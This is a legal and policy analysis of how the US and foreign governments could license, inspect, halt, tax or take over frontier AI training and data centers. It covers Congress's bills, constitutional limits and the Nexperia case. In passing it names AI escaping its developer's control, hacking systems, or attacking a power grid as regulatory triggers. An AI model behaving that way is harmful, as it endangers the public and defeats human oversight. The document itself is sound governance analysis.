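Congress could lawfully require a license for the largest training runs, as long as the statute set clear limits and gave developers a quick way to reach a judge. It could also buy half of every major AI company, but it probably couldn't take that half without paying, even if it called the transfer a tax. No such law exists yet, but by December 2026 members of Congress had drafted several bills to control frontier models, and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced one for public ownership.

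### Writing the license law

A licensing law would forbid training runs above a certain size without federal approval, and would let officials inspect the cluster and order a halt. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls such a system "approval regulation." Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, so the paper favors strict rules. But most of it is about how such rules could fail in court.

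An AI law could copy three existing regulatory systems. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design, then separately approves the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a drug from laboratory research through human trials and after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a license to run it. An AI law could likewise require a developer to get approval before training a model, before releasing its weights, and before offering access to it over the internet.

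Mark and Scher conclude that the president couldn't set this up alone, because the major questions doctrine and other rules of administrative law require a new act of Congress. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, which set up the voluntary early-access system, disclaimed any authority for "mandatory governmental licensing", as the Center for American Progress points out. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, argues that the administration has built a de facto licensing system anyway, partly through its export directive to Anthropic. Even if it has, running such a system doesn't give officials the legal authority for it.

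Congress should therefore name the agency, define what needs a license, and expressly include the power to stop a training run. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July, would do the first well by creating an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with narrow power to write rules (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The July version would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment in an emergency (Whitford, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, 2026). But a court might not let officials use that power to stop a training run, because training isn't deployment.

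The size limit is harder to write than it looks. Suppose the law required a license above 10²⁶ operations, and a developer used all of the Denton site, which has the capacity of 253,000 H100s. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory, and a large run might achieve 40% of that:

253,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (1.0 × 10²⁰) ≈ 1 million seconds, or between 11 and 12 days.

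A rule that applied only once a run passed the limit would give officials less than two weeks' warning, so the law has to cover planned runs. It also has to specify whether smaller runs count together if they produce one model, and whether to include computing used to generate training data or retrain a finished model. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the license by splitting up the work. Because training methods improve, the agency also needs power to change the limit, and Congress should tell it what to consider when it does.

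Anthropic has suggested adding a financial test. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The budget test is useful because it would cover a rich laboratory that sells nothing, while leaving out nearly all universities.

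Officials also need a standard for ordering a halt. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. A judge could apply that standard fairly easily, but it suits a finished model that can be tested, and it may not be clear what a model can do until its training is nearly over. A law that aims to stop dangerous training would need grounds that officials can act on earlier, such as a developer's failure to secure the weights or to run required tests at set points during training.

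### Notice, a hearing and a judge

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to be heard. Mark and Scher discuss the matching clause in the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states, and consider the risk it poses to a licensing law negligible. They still advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. This matters because due process protects a license that someone holds or has a right to receive, but not the hope of getting one. A developer that passes the required tests has a right to approval if the law obliges the agency to grant it, but a much weaker claim if the agency is free to refuse.

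The government can sometimes act first and hold the hearing later. In *Hodel*, the strip-mining case, the Supreme Court also upheld the immediate shutdown of mines that posed an imminent danger. The mine operator could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Court accepted the immediate suspension but required the state to offer a prompt hearing afterwards, because otherwise the trainer could serve the whole penalty before anyone heard his side. A developer at Denton would be in the same position if it had to wait two weeks for a hearing, because the run in the example would have finished by then.

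Proposals differ on whether a judge should have to approve a halt in advance. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could only ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and no other agency could suspend it. Anthropic's preference is understandable after the June letter it received. Going to court first takes longer, but judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so.

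A sensible compromise would let officials halt a run for a few days if they gave written reasons. To extend the halt, they would have to persuade a judge. The statute should also state that the ordinary rules on judicial review apply, because their absence left Anthropic with few options in June. The agency might need a jury trial to impose large fines, since the Supreme Court required one for civil penalties for securities fraud in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024).

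Slow rulemaking could be a bigger problem than any lawsuit. Mark and Scher see the procedures that agencies must follow as the largest obstacle to approval regulation. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its main rules, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will be about six times as large after those 18 months. Congress could avoid some of this delay by putting the first threshold in the statute.

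A developer is unlikely to get compensation for a short halt, for the reasons that defeated the gold-mine owners.

### Is a training run speech?

A developer could also challenge a license requirement under the First Amendment, and the outcome would depend heavily on which test the court used. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the rule is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny requires only that the interest be important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and that the rule not burden much more speech than necessary.

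The best-known case on software is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed an export license before he could publish his encryption program, Snuffle. He argued that the requirement kept him from teaching the program or discussing it at conferences. A district judge and a Ninth Circuit panel both agreed that source code is speech. But as Mark and Scher read the decision, it did not protect object code, which gives instructions to a machine rather than to people. The case ended without a Supreme Court ruling and isn't binding.

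From this, they conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A researcher can explain an algorithm to a colleague, but the weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn what the developer thinks. They also expect courts to protect text that people create with a model as those people's own speech, without giving the model any speech rights.

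That last point gives developers a better argument than one based on their weights. If people speak through models, a limit on building models restricts a means of speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers. The first $100,000 of paper and ink each year was exempt, so a few large publishers paid nearly all the tax. A license requirement for only the largest training runs would also burden an input to speech and affect only a handful of companies.

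However, Minnesota had singled out the press, while a compute threshold would apply equally to a chatbot and a model that designs proteins. The government would also have a safety reason for treating the largest runs differently. A court would therefore probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most, as the Supreme Court did when it upheld the TikTok law. The government would still need evidence that such runs carry a real risk.

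A limit on training runs is harder to defend legally if officials grant licenses according to what a model might say. Refusing a license because a model criticized the president would be plainly unconstitutional. Refusing one because a model explained how to make nerve gas would also depend on content, though the government's interest would be far stronger. A drafter could avoid some of this difficulty by basing the decision on what a model can do, such as break into computer systems.

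Mark and Scher treat limits on releasing weights or offering access to a model as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a permit requirement that applies before publication. They think courts would allow these limits with proper safeguards, even if the First Amendment covers models. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide quickly, go to court itself and get a prompt ruling. A licensing law with those features should survive a First Amendment challenge.

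Scientific papers are much better protected. Some people want the government to classify dangerous AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher support the idea but accept that it would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional unless publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A training algorithm would usually be harder to fit into that exception than a bomb design, so a law that licensed training would have a better chance in court if it did not restrict research papers.

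### Inspecting the cluster

Under the Fourth Amendment, inspectors normally need a warrant to search a business without its consent. *New York v. Burger* (1987) is the main case on the exception for closely regulated industries. Police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his license and his list of vehicles. He had neither, so they searched the yard and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspecting such an industry without a warrant:

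- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
- The statute tells owners that inspections will happen and limits their time, place and scope, so that it does the job of a warrant.

The Court made clear in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that few industries count as closely regulated. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the rule 5–4 because owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision maker. It noted that it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It declined to add hotels because running one poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare.

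Data centers have no long history of close regulation either. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case, the Court said an industry need not be old to qualify, because otherwise inspectors could never make unannounced visits to a new and dangerous one such as nuclear power. A detailed licensing law with good evidence of danger might bring frontier training within the exception, though a cautious drafter wouldn't depend on that. The law could let an owner object to a judge before an inspection but require the owner to preserve the records in the meantime. Inspectors could also get a warrant under a neutral inspection schedule, without suspecting anyone of a crime. A training run lasts days or weeks, so neither step would hinder inspectors much.

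Inspecting the building wouldn't reveal much about the model, however. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, examines what happens when the government asks a cloud company to report on its customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data, and customers can often keep the only keys. They also offer confidential computing, which runs calculations in an isolated part of the hardware that the cloud company can't see into.

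Lu argues that customers who use these protections can reasonably expect privacy, even though their data are on someone else's machines. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. Lu accepts that the doctrine may cover usage records, such as how much computing a customer bought, but not that it covers encrypted content. If a cloud company searched that content only because the government told it to, a court might treat the company as a government agent. A vague clause in the terms of service would not necessarily show that the customer had agreed to the search.

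At Denton, CoreWeave could therefore report the size and length of a job with little legal difficulty. If officials made CoreWeave open a customer's training data, the customer would have a serious Fourth Amendment claim, even if the company didn't object.

Lu also considers the cloud company's own speech rights. She thinks the government can require routine, objective figures, but that forcing a company to judge whether a customer's model is dangerous raises First Amendment concerns. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on foreign customers came close to requiring such judgments, because it left unclear who would decide whether a model could aid cyberattacks, and how. Her most ambitious argument is that making a company write software to decrypt its customers' data would be compelled speech, because code is expressive.

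That argument is plausible but untested. Since 1994, federal law has required phone companies to build networks that allow wiretaps, and courts haven't treated this as compelled speech. But the law generally doesn't require them to decrypt messages when only the customer has the key, so it doesn't settle the question. Congress can avoid most of the problem by placing the main reporting duty on the developer, which knows what it is training and needs no secret access to its own files. The cloud company would then only need to supply usage figures for checking the developer's report.

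### Half the shares

Sen. Bernie Sanders wants the public to own AI companies as well as regulate them, and to be able to slow AI down. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he argues that AI was built on humanity's existing knowledge and the work of tens of millions of people. He introduced the bill on June 18, 2026.

Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, each covered company would pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held half of the company's shares. This would require issuing as many new shares as already exist. A company with 100 million shares would give the Treasury another 100 million, and a founder with 20 million would fall from a 20% stake to 10%. The Treasury would receive the same mix of share classes as existing owners hold, so founders couldn't keep control through special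 shares with extra votes. Whenever the company later issued a share to an employee or investor, it would also have to issue one to the Treasury. The penalty for underpaying uses a target of 60%, which would require three new shares for every two old ones.

The tax would cover more than the famous developers. It applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia would clearly qualify, and both CoreWeave and Core Scientific at Denton might too. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI business completely. Google would have to split off its AI work, and Amazon could no longer own part of Anthropic, because no company with another business could hold shares in an AI company.

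Under the bill, a seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose directors. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits. With half the votes, the commission could block many decisions but couldn't always impose its own. The bill also forbids it to use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. This rule is meant to protect competition, but it would also seem to prevent the commission from voting to slow every company at once, which a licensing law could do directly.

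Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and that paying out 5% a year would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic works, since 5% is $350 billion and the country has about 340 million people. The source of the cash is less clear, because under the bill no payment may require the fund to sell shares, and fast-growing AI companies tend to spend their money on data centers rather than dividends.

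### A tax or a taking?

Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, made the main constitutional objection in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy before Sanders released the bill's text. He argues that shares are private property and that confiscating half of them is as much a taking as confiscating all of them. In *Loretto*, the Supreme Court found a taking of only the space for a cable. He thinks calling the plan a tax makes no difference, because control over a company is one of its owners' main rights and Sanders openly wants that control. Otherwise, he says, the government could take a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights. He adds that developers who illegally used other people's work should face lawsuits from those people, because a government stake would not compensate them.

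Supporters of the bill can cite *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), in which the Supreme Court repeated that taxes aren't takings. Sanders's tax also applies to a company that does a certain kind of business, as an excise normally does. And because the company would issue new shares, it wouldn't give up any asset it already owned.

The last answer probably fails. The company would keep its chips, but its shareholders would lose half their votes and half their claim to future profits. In *Horne*, the government had to pay because it demanded the raisins themselves, and a demand for shares looks similar. The size of the tax also depends only on the number of shares, not on how much AI business a company does, so a court might strike it down as an unapportioned direct tax on property. The Supreme Court has never drawn a precise line between a tax and a taking, but this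 proposal would count as a taking under most lines it could draw.

Calling the measure a tax would still help the government at first. A federal statute generally bars lawsuits to stop the collection of a tax, so a company may have to pay and then sue for a refund. The Treasury could hold and vote half of the company's shares during the case. To get an exception, the company would have to show that the government had no chance of winning.

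### Buying a stake or bargaining for one

The government can avoid the takings problem by paying. It could buy shares on the market, or Congress could authorize it to take them at fair value. But by Sanders's estimate, half the industry would cost about as much as the federal government spends in a year.

The government can also ask for shares in return for help. Intel agreed in 2025 to give the government nearly 10% of its shares in exchange for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants Congress had already funded. Somin considers this approach legally doubtful too, but less obviously unconstitutional than confiscation. Its legality depends largely on whether the company really had a choice and whether Congress allowed the agency to ask for shares.

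During the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion and demanded nearly 80% of its equity in return. Starr International, an AIG shareholder, sued. In 2015 a judge held that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand the shares, but awarded nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. In 2017 the Federal Circuit threw out the shareholder's claim in *Starr International v. United States* because it belonged to AIG, which had decided not to sue. If an AI company's managers accepted such a deal, shareholders who disliked it might likewise have no remedy.

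| Method | What the owners get | Main legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory transfer of existing shares | Nothing, unless a court orders payment | A taking without compensation |
| Tax paid in new shares (Sanders) | Nothing | Probably a taking or an unapportioned direct tax |
| Purchase at market value | Full price | Few, but Congress must provide the money |
| Shares in exchange for subsidies | A grant, loan or contract for the company | Whether Congress allowed the exchange and the company freely agreed |

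The government should not use licensing to get shares cheaply. If an agency approved a training run only after the developer handed over 10% of its stock, the developer could argue that the government was selling the permit for property unrelated to safety. The Supreme Court has forbidden similar demands in cases about building permits, though it hasn't applied that rule to shares.

Any public stake also gives the government conflicting roles. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). A government that needed dividends from Anthropic might hesitate to halt the company's most profitable model. This is a good reason to keep the licensing agency separate from whoever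 manages the shares.

### What the companies signed in September

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement with four layers of controls. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking into systems. An internal team will check that the controls work, an independent auditor will assess them, and a board committee will oversee the whole process.

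The accord's four commitments are not legally enforceable, and they do not limit the size of a training run or require a company to stop one. There is no government-appointed auditor or agreed testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories did accept, however, that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

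The promises could still have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would risk FTC action. The signatories also agreed to meet and develop common safety standards. If they went further and agreed to slow down together, they might face antitrust claims, and the accord would not protect them.

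On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report due within 120 days. The Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Hashim and colleagues. That makes the accord's promise more specific, but no statute appears to let the Force punish a company that misses the date. On December 4, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described the accord as voluntary.

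### Bills to make it compulsory

Congress could turn such promises into legal duties in several ways. Hashim and colleagues consider three bills serious. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced around the start of December, would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Another, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under all three bills, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee testing, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

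The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a limit on training. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials set limits on how fast a developer's models improve or on the resources used to build them. Those resources presumably include compute, but the law would have a better chance of surviving a challenge under the major questions doctrine if its text named training runs explicitly.

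Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Introduced in September, it would permanently forbid developing superintelligence and require government authorization to develop other advanced models. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, violators could face up to 20 years in prison and lose assets connected to the violation. Because the penalties are so severe, courts would insist on a precise definition of superintelligence, which the field doesn't have.

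All of these bills will lapse in January, but their sponsors can reintroduce them in a friendlier Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump has resisted measures that could slow the industry, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. If every member voted and every Democrat supported a licensing law, overriding his veto would still take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

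## What powers do governments outside the United States hold?

In an emergency, the British and Chinese governments could requisition a private data center under existing statutes, while an American president would mostly need a new one. The European Union can make some chip factories fill urgent orders first, and since August 2026 it has been able to make a developer withdraw a model from the European market, but the power to take property remains with its member states. One of them, the Netherlands, used a 1952 law on a private chip company in 2025, and the company's Chinese owner wants billions in compensation.

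| Law | Trigger | What officials can order | Payment | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An urgent emergency, including war or terrorism | Requisition, confiscation or destruction of property | Optional under the act, but human rights law limits this | Courts can quash the regulations |
| UK: National Security and Investment Act 2021 | An acquisition that may threaten national security | Conditions, a block or a forced sale | None required | Yes, normally within 28 days |
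| EU: Chips Act | A chip shortage that the Council declares a crisis | Certain chip plants must fill an order first | Fair and reasonable price | Court of Justice |
| EU: AI Act | A breach of the act or a serious risk | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | None | Court of Justice |
| Netherlands: Goods Availability Act | A minister's judgment that preparing for an emergency requires it | Owners must keep goods available | Apparently, for financial loss | Apparently no ruling on the 2025 order |
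| China: National Defense Mobilization Law | National mobilization | Requisition of goods, facilities and premises | For direct economic loss | Not of the mobilization itself |

### The United Kingdom

British courts can't strike down an act of Parliament for taking property without payment, so owners depend on the wording of each statute and on human rights law.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an act of Parliament could. Section 22 expressly allows the "requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)". The regulations can also require people to perform particular functions, so ministers could probably make a data center's engineers keep a job running. The American plant-seizure statute of 1948 gives the president no such power over individual employees.

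Ministers can use these powers only in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or when war or terrorism threatens its security. Damage to welfare includes loss of life and disruption of energy supplies or communications. The need must be urgent, and ministers can't duplicate existing powers unless those might be too slow or too weak. A model attacking the power grid from a British data center would easily meet this test, but not a shortage of computing time for universities. The case is harder if officials only fear what a model might do, because the emergency must at least be "about to occur".

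The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven days if both houses of Parliament haven't approved them. Ministers can make new ones, but the six-month requisition priced earlier would need seven sets in a row. The measures must also be proportionate. The government didn't use Part 2 even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it relied on public health laws instead.

British law on compensation for property the government takes mostly comes from two wartime disputes. In 1916 the War Office took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London for the Royal Flying Corps. Government lawyers argued that the Crown could take the hotel under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise without a statute, and so had no legal duty to pay. In *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled for the hotel. An 1842 statute already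 let the government take land for defense if it paid compensation, and ministers couldn't avoid that condition by relying on the prerogative. Truman's lawyers met much the same objection in the steel case.

In 1942 British forces blew up Burmah Oil's installations near Rangoon to keep them from the Japanese. The US Supreme Court refused compensation on almost the same facts in *Caltex*, which concerned oil terminals in Manila, but the House of Lords held 3–2 in *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* (1964) that the government had to pay. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys in war or in expectation of it. The act also applied to past losses, so the ruling brought Burmah Oil no compensation.

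The 1965 act covers only damage and destruction. If the Army destroyed a cluster to keep it from an invader, the owner would have no claim under the *Burmah Oil* rule, but the owner could still rely on the older cases if the Army ran its own jobs on the cluster.

Human rights law has become more important since 1965. Article 1 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights entitles both people and companies to the "peaceful enjoyment" of their possessions. When a state takes ownership of property, the European Court of Human Rights normally expects it to pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value, though not always the full value. In *Lithgow v United Kingdom* (1986), the court accepted the terms on which Britain had nationalized aircraft and shipbuilding companies, although the former shareholders said they had received far too little. A state doesn't normally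 have to pay when it only controls how owners use their property, but the controls must not burden them excessively.

A British judge could quash emergency regulations that took a computing cluster without compensation. If an act of Parliament did the same, the judge could only declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, and the act would stay in force.

Ministers have used the National Security and Investment Act 2021 much more often. It lets them review, attach conditions to, block or unwind acquisitions that may threaten national security. Buyers must notify the government of many deals in listed fields, which include AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure. The act also covers purchases of assets, so ministers could review a sale of accelerators or model weights even if no company was sold. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia, the Chinese-owned company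 in the later Dutch case, to sell at least 86% of a chip factory in Newport, Wales, that it had taken over the year before.

An owner forced to sell receives the sale price, which may be low because buyers know the owner has no choice. The act lets the government give financial help but doesn't require it. In 2024 the High Court rejected an argument by LetterOne, an investment company with Russian founders, that the government should have compensated it for having to sell a British broadband business. The act gives ministers no power over an owner unless there is a deal to review, so they couldn't use it to take over or stop an established data center whose owner hasn't made one.

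### What the EU can order

The EU's closest equivalent to an American rated order is in Article 26 of its 2023 Chips Act. The Commission, the EU's executive, can use it only in a "semiconductor crisis". In such a crisis, serious disruption has caused a significant chip shortage that keeps critical sectors from getting or repairing essential products, with serious effects. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, decides whether to activate the crisis stage, for up to 12 months at a time.

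The Commission can then make certain chip plants accept an order and fill it before their other business, at a "fair and reasonable price". It must hear the company first, and it can't issue the order if the company lacks the capacity or would suffer particular hardship. The company isn't liable for contracts it has to break to fill the order. A company that refuses to prioritize the order can owe up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day it refuses.

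This power applies to chip plants and semiconductors, so it doesn't cover data centers or computing time. A data center operator might benefit from a priority order, because digital infrastructure is one of the act's critical sectors, but European factories couldn't supply the accelerators the operator would want. In the memorandum to *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), its proposed replacement for the act, the European Commission accepts that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips.

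A European chip company that receives a priority order from a foreign government must tell the European Commission. If the foreign order would significantly affect critical sectors in Europe, the Commission can issue its own priority order. This could cause a conflict with Washington if, for example, a chipmaker in Germany received priority orders from both.

The EU's 2024 regulation on emergencies in the internal market is even less useful for obtaining compute. It excludes semiconductors, and although some of its measures cover services, the Commission can request priority only for the supply of goods. The Commission must also tell the company that it "remains free to refuse". A company that accepts and then deliberately fails to deliver can be fined at most €100,000.

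The EU's proposed Chips Act 2.0, published on June 3, 2026, wouldn't extend priority orders to data centers. The orders could go to chip plants that have applied for special EU recognition, plants that accepted the possibility in return for public money, and companies in the chip supply chain already under a foreign priority order. Euronews (2026) described an earlier draft as covering publicly subsidized plants. The law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that the crisis powers "may reach deep into corporate autonomy", which is true for chipmakers but not for companies that only rent out computing time. In the proposal's memorandum, the European Commission writes that it, rather than the Council, would activate the crisis stage. If the final law does the same, member governments will lose a check they have now.

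The EU has much more power over models. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if its evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Court of Justice can review the fine.

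The Commission's power under Article 93 is clearer than the American letter that shut down Fable 5, and it has better safeguards. It also applies only to the European market, so a developer that can tell where its users are could keep serving everyone else. But the AI Act doesn't cover research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission couldn't use Article 93 to halt a training run in Finland.

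### Public ownership under EU law

Article 345 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that the EU treaties "in no way prejudice" the member states' systems of property ownership. EU law therefore contains no requirement of private ownership that would prevent France from deciding that its largest clusters should be public.

The Court of Justice of the European Union set limits on that freedom in *Netherlands v Essent* (2013). Dutch law barred private investors from buying shares in the companies that run local gas and electricity networks, and barred those companies from belonging to the same group as a business that produces or sells energy. Essent and two other energy companies challenged the law. The Court held that Article 345 covered the ban on private investors but did not exempt it from the rules on free movement of capital. The Netherlands could still defend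 the restriction, and its reasons for choosing public ownership could count in its favor. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the law in 2015.

If the Netherlands banned private ownership of clusters above 100 megawatts, it would have to show that the ban served a public interest and went no further than necessary. American courts also apply federal law to property that states have created, as the river cases showed, but an EU member state has more latitude than an American state to justify an ownership rule that conflicts with the common market.

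Article 345 doesn't settle whether the government must pay. Article 17 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation, in good time, for anyone deprived of property. The charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. In other cases, owners must rely on their national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

### The Dutch order to Nexperia

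Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company. On September 30, 2025, Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economic affairs minister, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which lets ministers order owners of goods to keep them available in preparation for an emergency. No minister had used it since it came into force in 1952, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

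In 2025, the Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs invoked the Goods Availability Act to intervene in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company. For one year, Nexperia could make no changes to its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel. The minister could also block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or the supply of its products, while normal production continued, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). He feared that Europe would lose access to critical technology and production capacity in an emergency. He also cited failures in how the company was run, including improper transfers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025).

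This was a form of regulation, because Wingtech kept its shares and Nexperia kept its factories, but a power to reverse any harmful decision comes close to control. It is also doubtful that the statute supported all of this power, since patents and staff appointments, unlike chips in a warehouse, are not goods. The minister could argue, however, that a company stripped of its technology would soon have no goods to supply.

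A court also intervened in the case. On October 1 the Enterprise Chamber, a section of the Amsterdam appeals court that handles company disputes, found "well founded reasons to doubt" how Nexperia was being run, DutchNews.nl's *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025) reported. The court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech, and took control away from the parent company.

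China responded by temporarily banning exports from a Nexperia factory there. The ban threatened European carmakers with a chip shortage, according to IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026). Karremans suspended his order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called the suspension a constructive step and welcomed China's measures to restore the supply of chips as "a show of goodwill". The suspension didn't return Nexperia to Wingtech, because the Enterprise Chamber's measures were separate from the order.

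The intervention may have kept some technology in Europe, but by May 2026 Nexperia's European and Chinese halves were largely operating separately. Nexperia has since sued Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies in Amsterdam for $2 billion. It alleges that they built a competing supply chain in China that disrupted its business (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). A Dutch court has also granted Nexperia an injunction to protect its intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations and said in early November that it had not yet been formally served, according to the state-run Global Times (*Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

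Wingtech has brought its own case in Dongguan, China, for at least 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion). It is suing under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies sue over discriminatory foreign measures. Reports differ on who would have to pay. Techzine's *Wingtech sues Nexperia for €1 billion* describes a claim for damages from the Netherlands. *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-run China Daily, names Nexperia and other defendants, whom Wingtech accuses of carrying out the Dutch measures or helping to enforce them. If the China Daily account is right, Nexperia could owe damages in China for obeying a binding Dutch order.

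A Dutch minister could use the Goods Availability Act more easily on a data center than on Nexperia's patents, because accelerators are goods. The encyclopedia article *Goods Availability Act* lists powers to forbid the use or processing of goods without a permit and to require owners to maintain them. An order could therefore keep accelerators in the country. Using the act to obtain computing time would be harder, because computing time is a service. The article also describes a right to compensation for financial loss, through negotiation with the minister or, if that fails, through a special commission.

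### China

China's National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since 2010, is the most direct of the foreign requisition powers. If the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can order a full or partial mobilization. In urgent cases, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can act first and report to the committee afterward. Once mobilization begins and official reserves run short, the authorities can requisition civilian goods, facilities and premises, and every organization must comply. The law exempts property such as household necessities and children's homes, but not servers.

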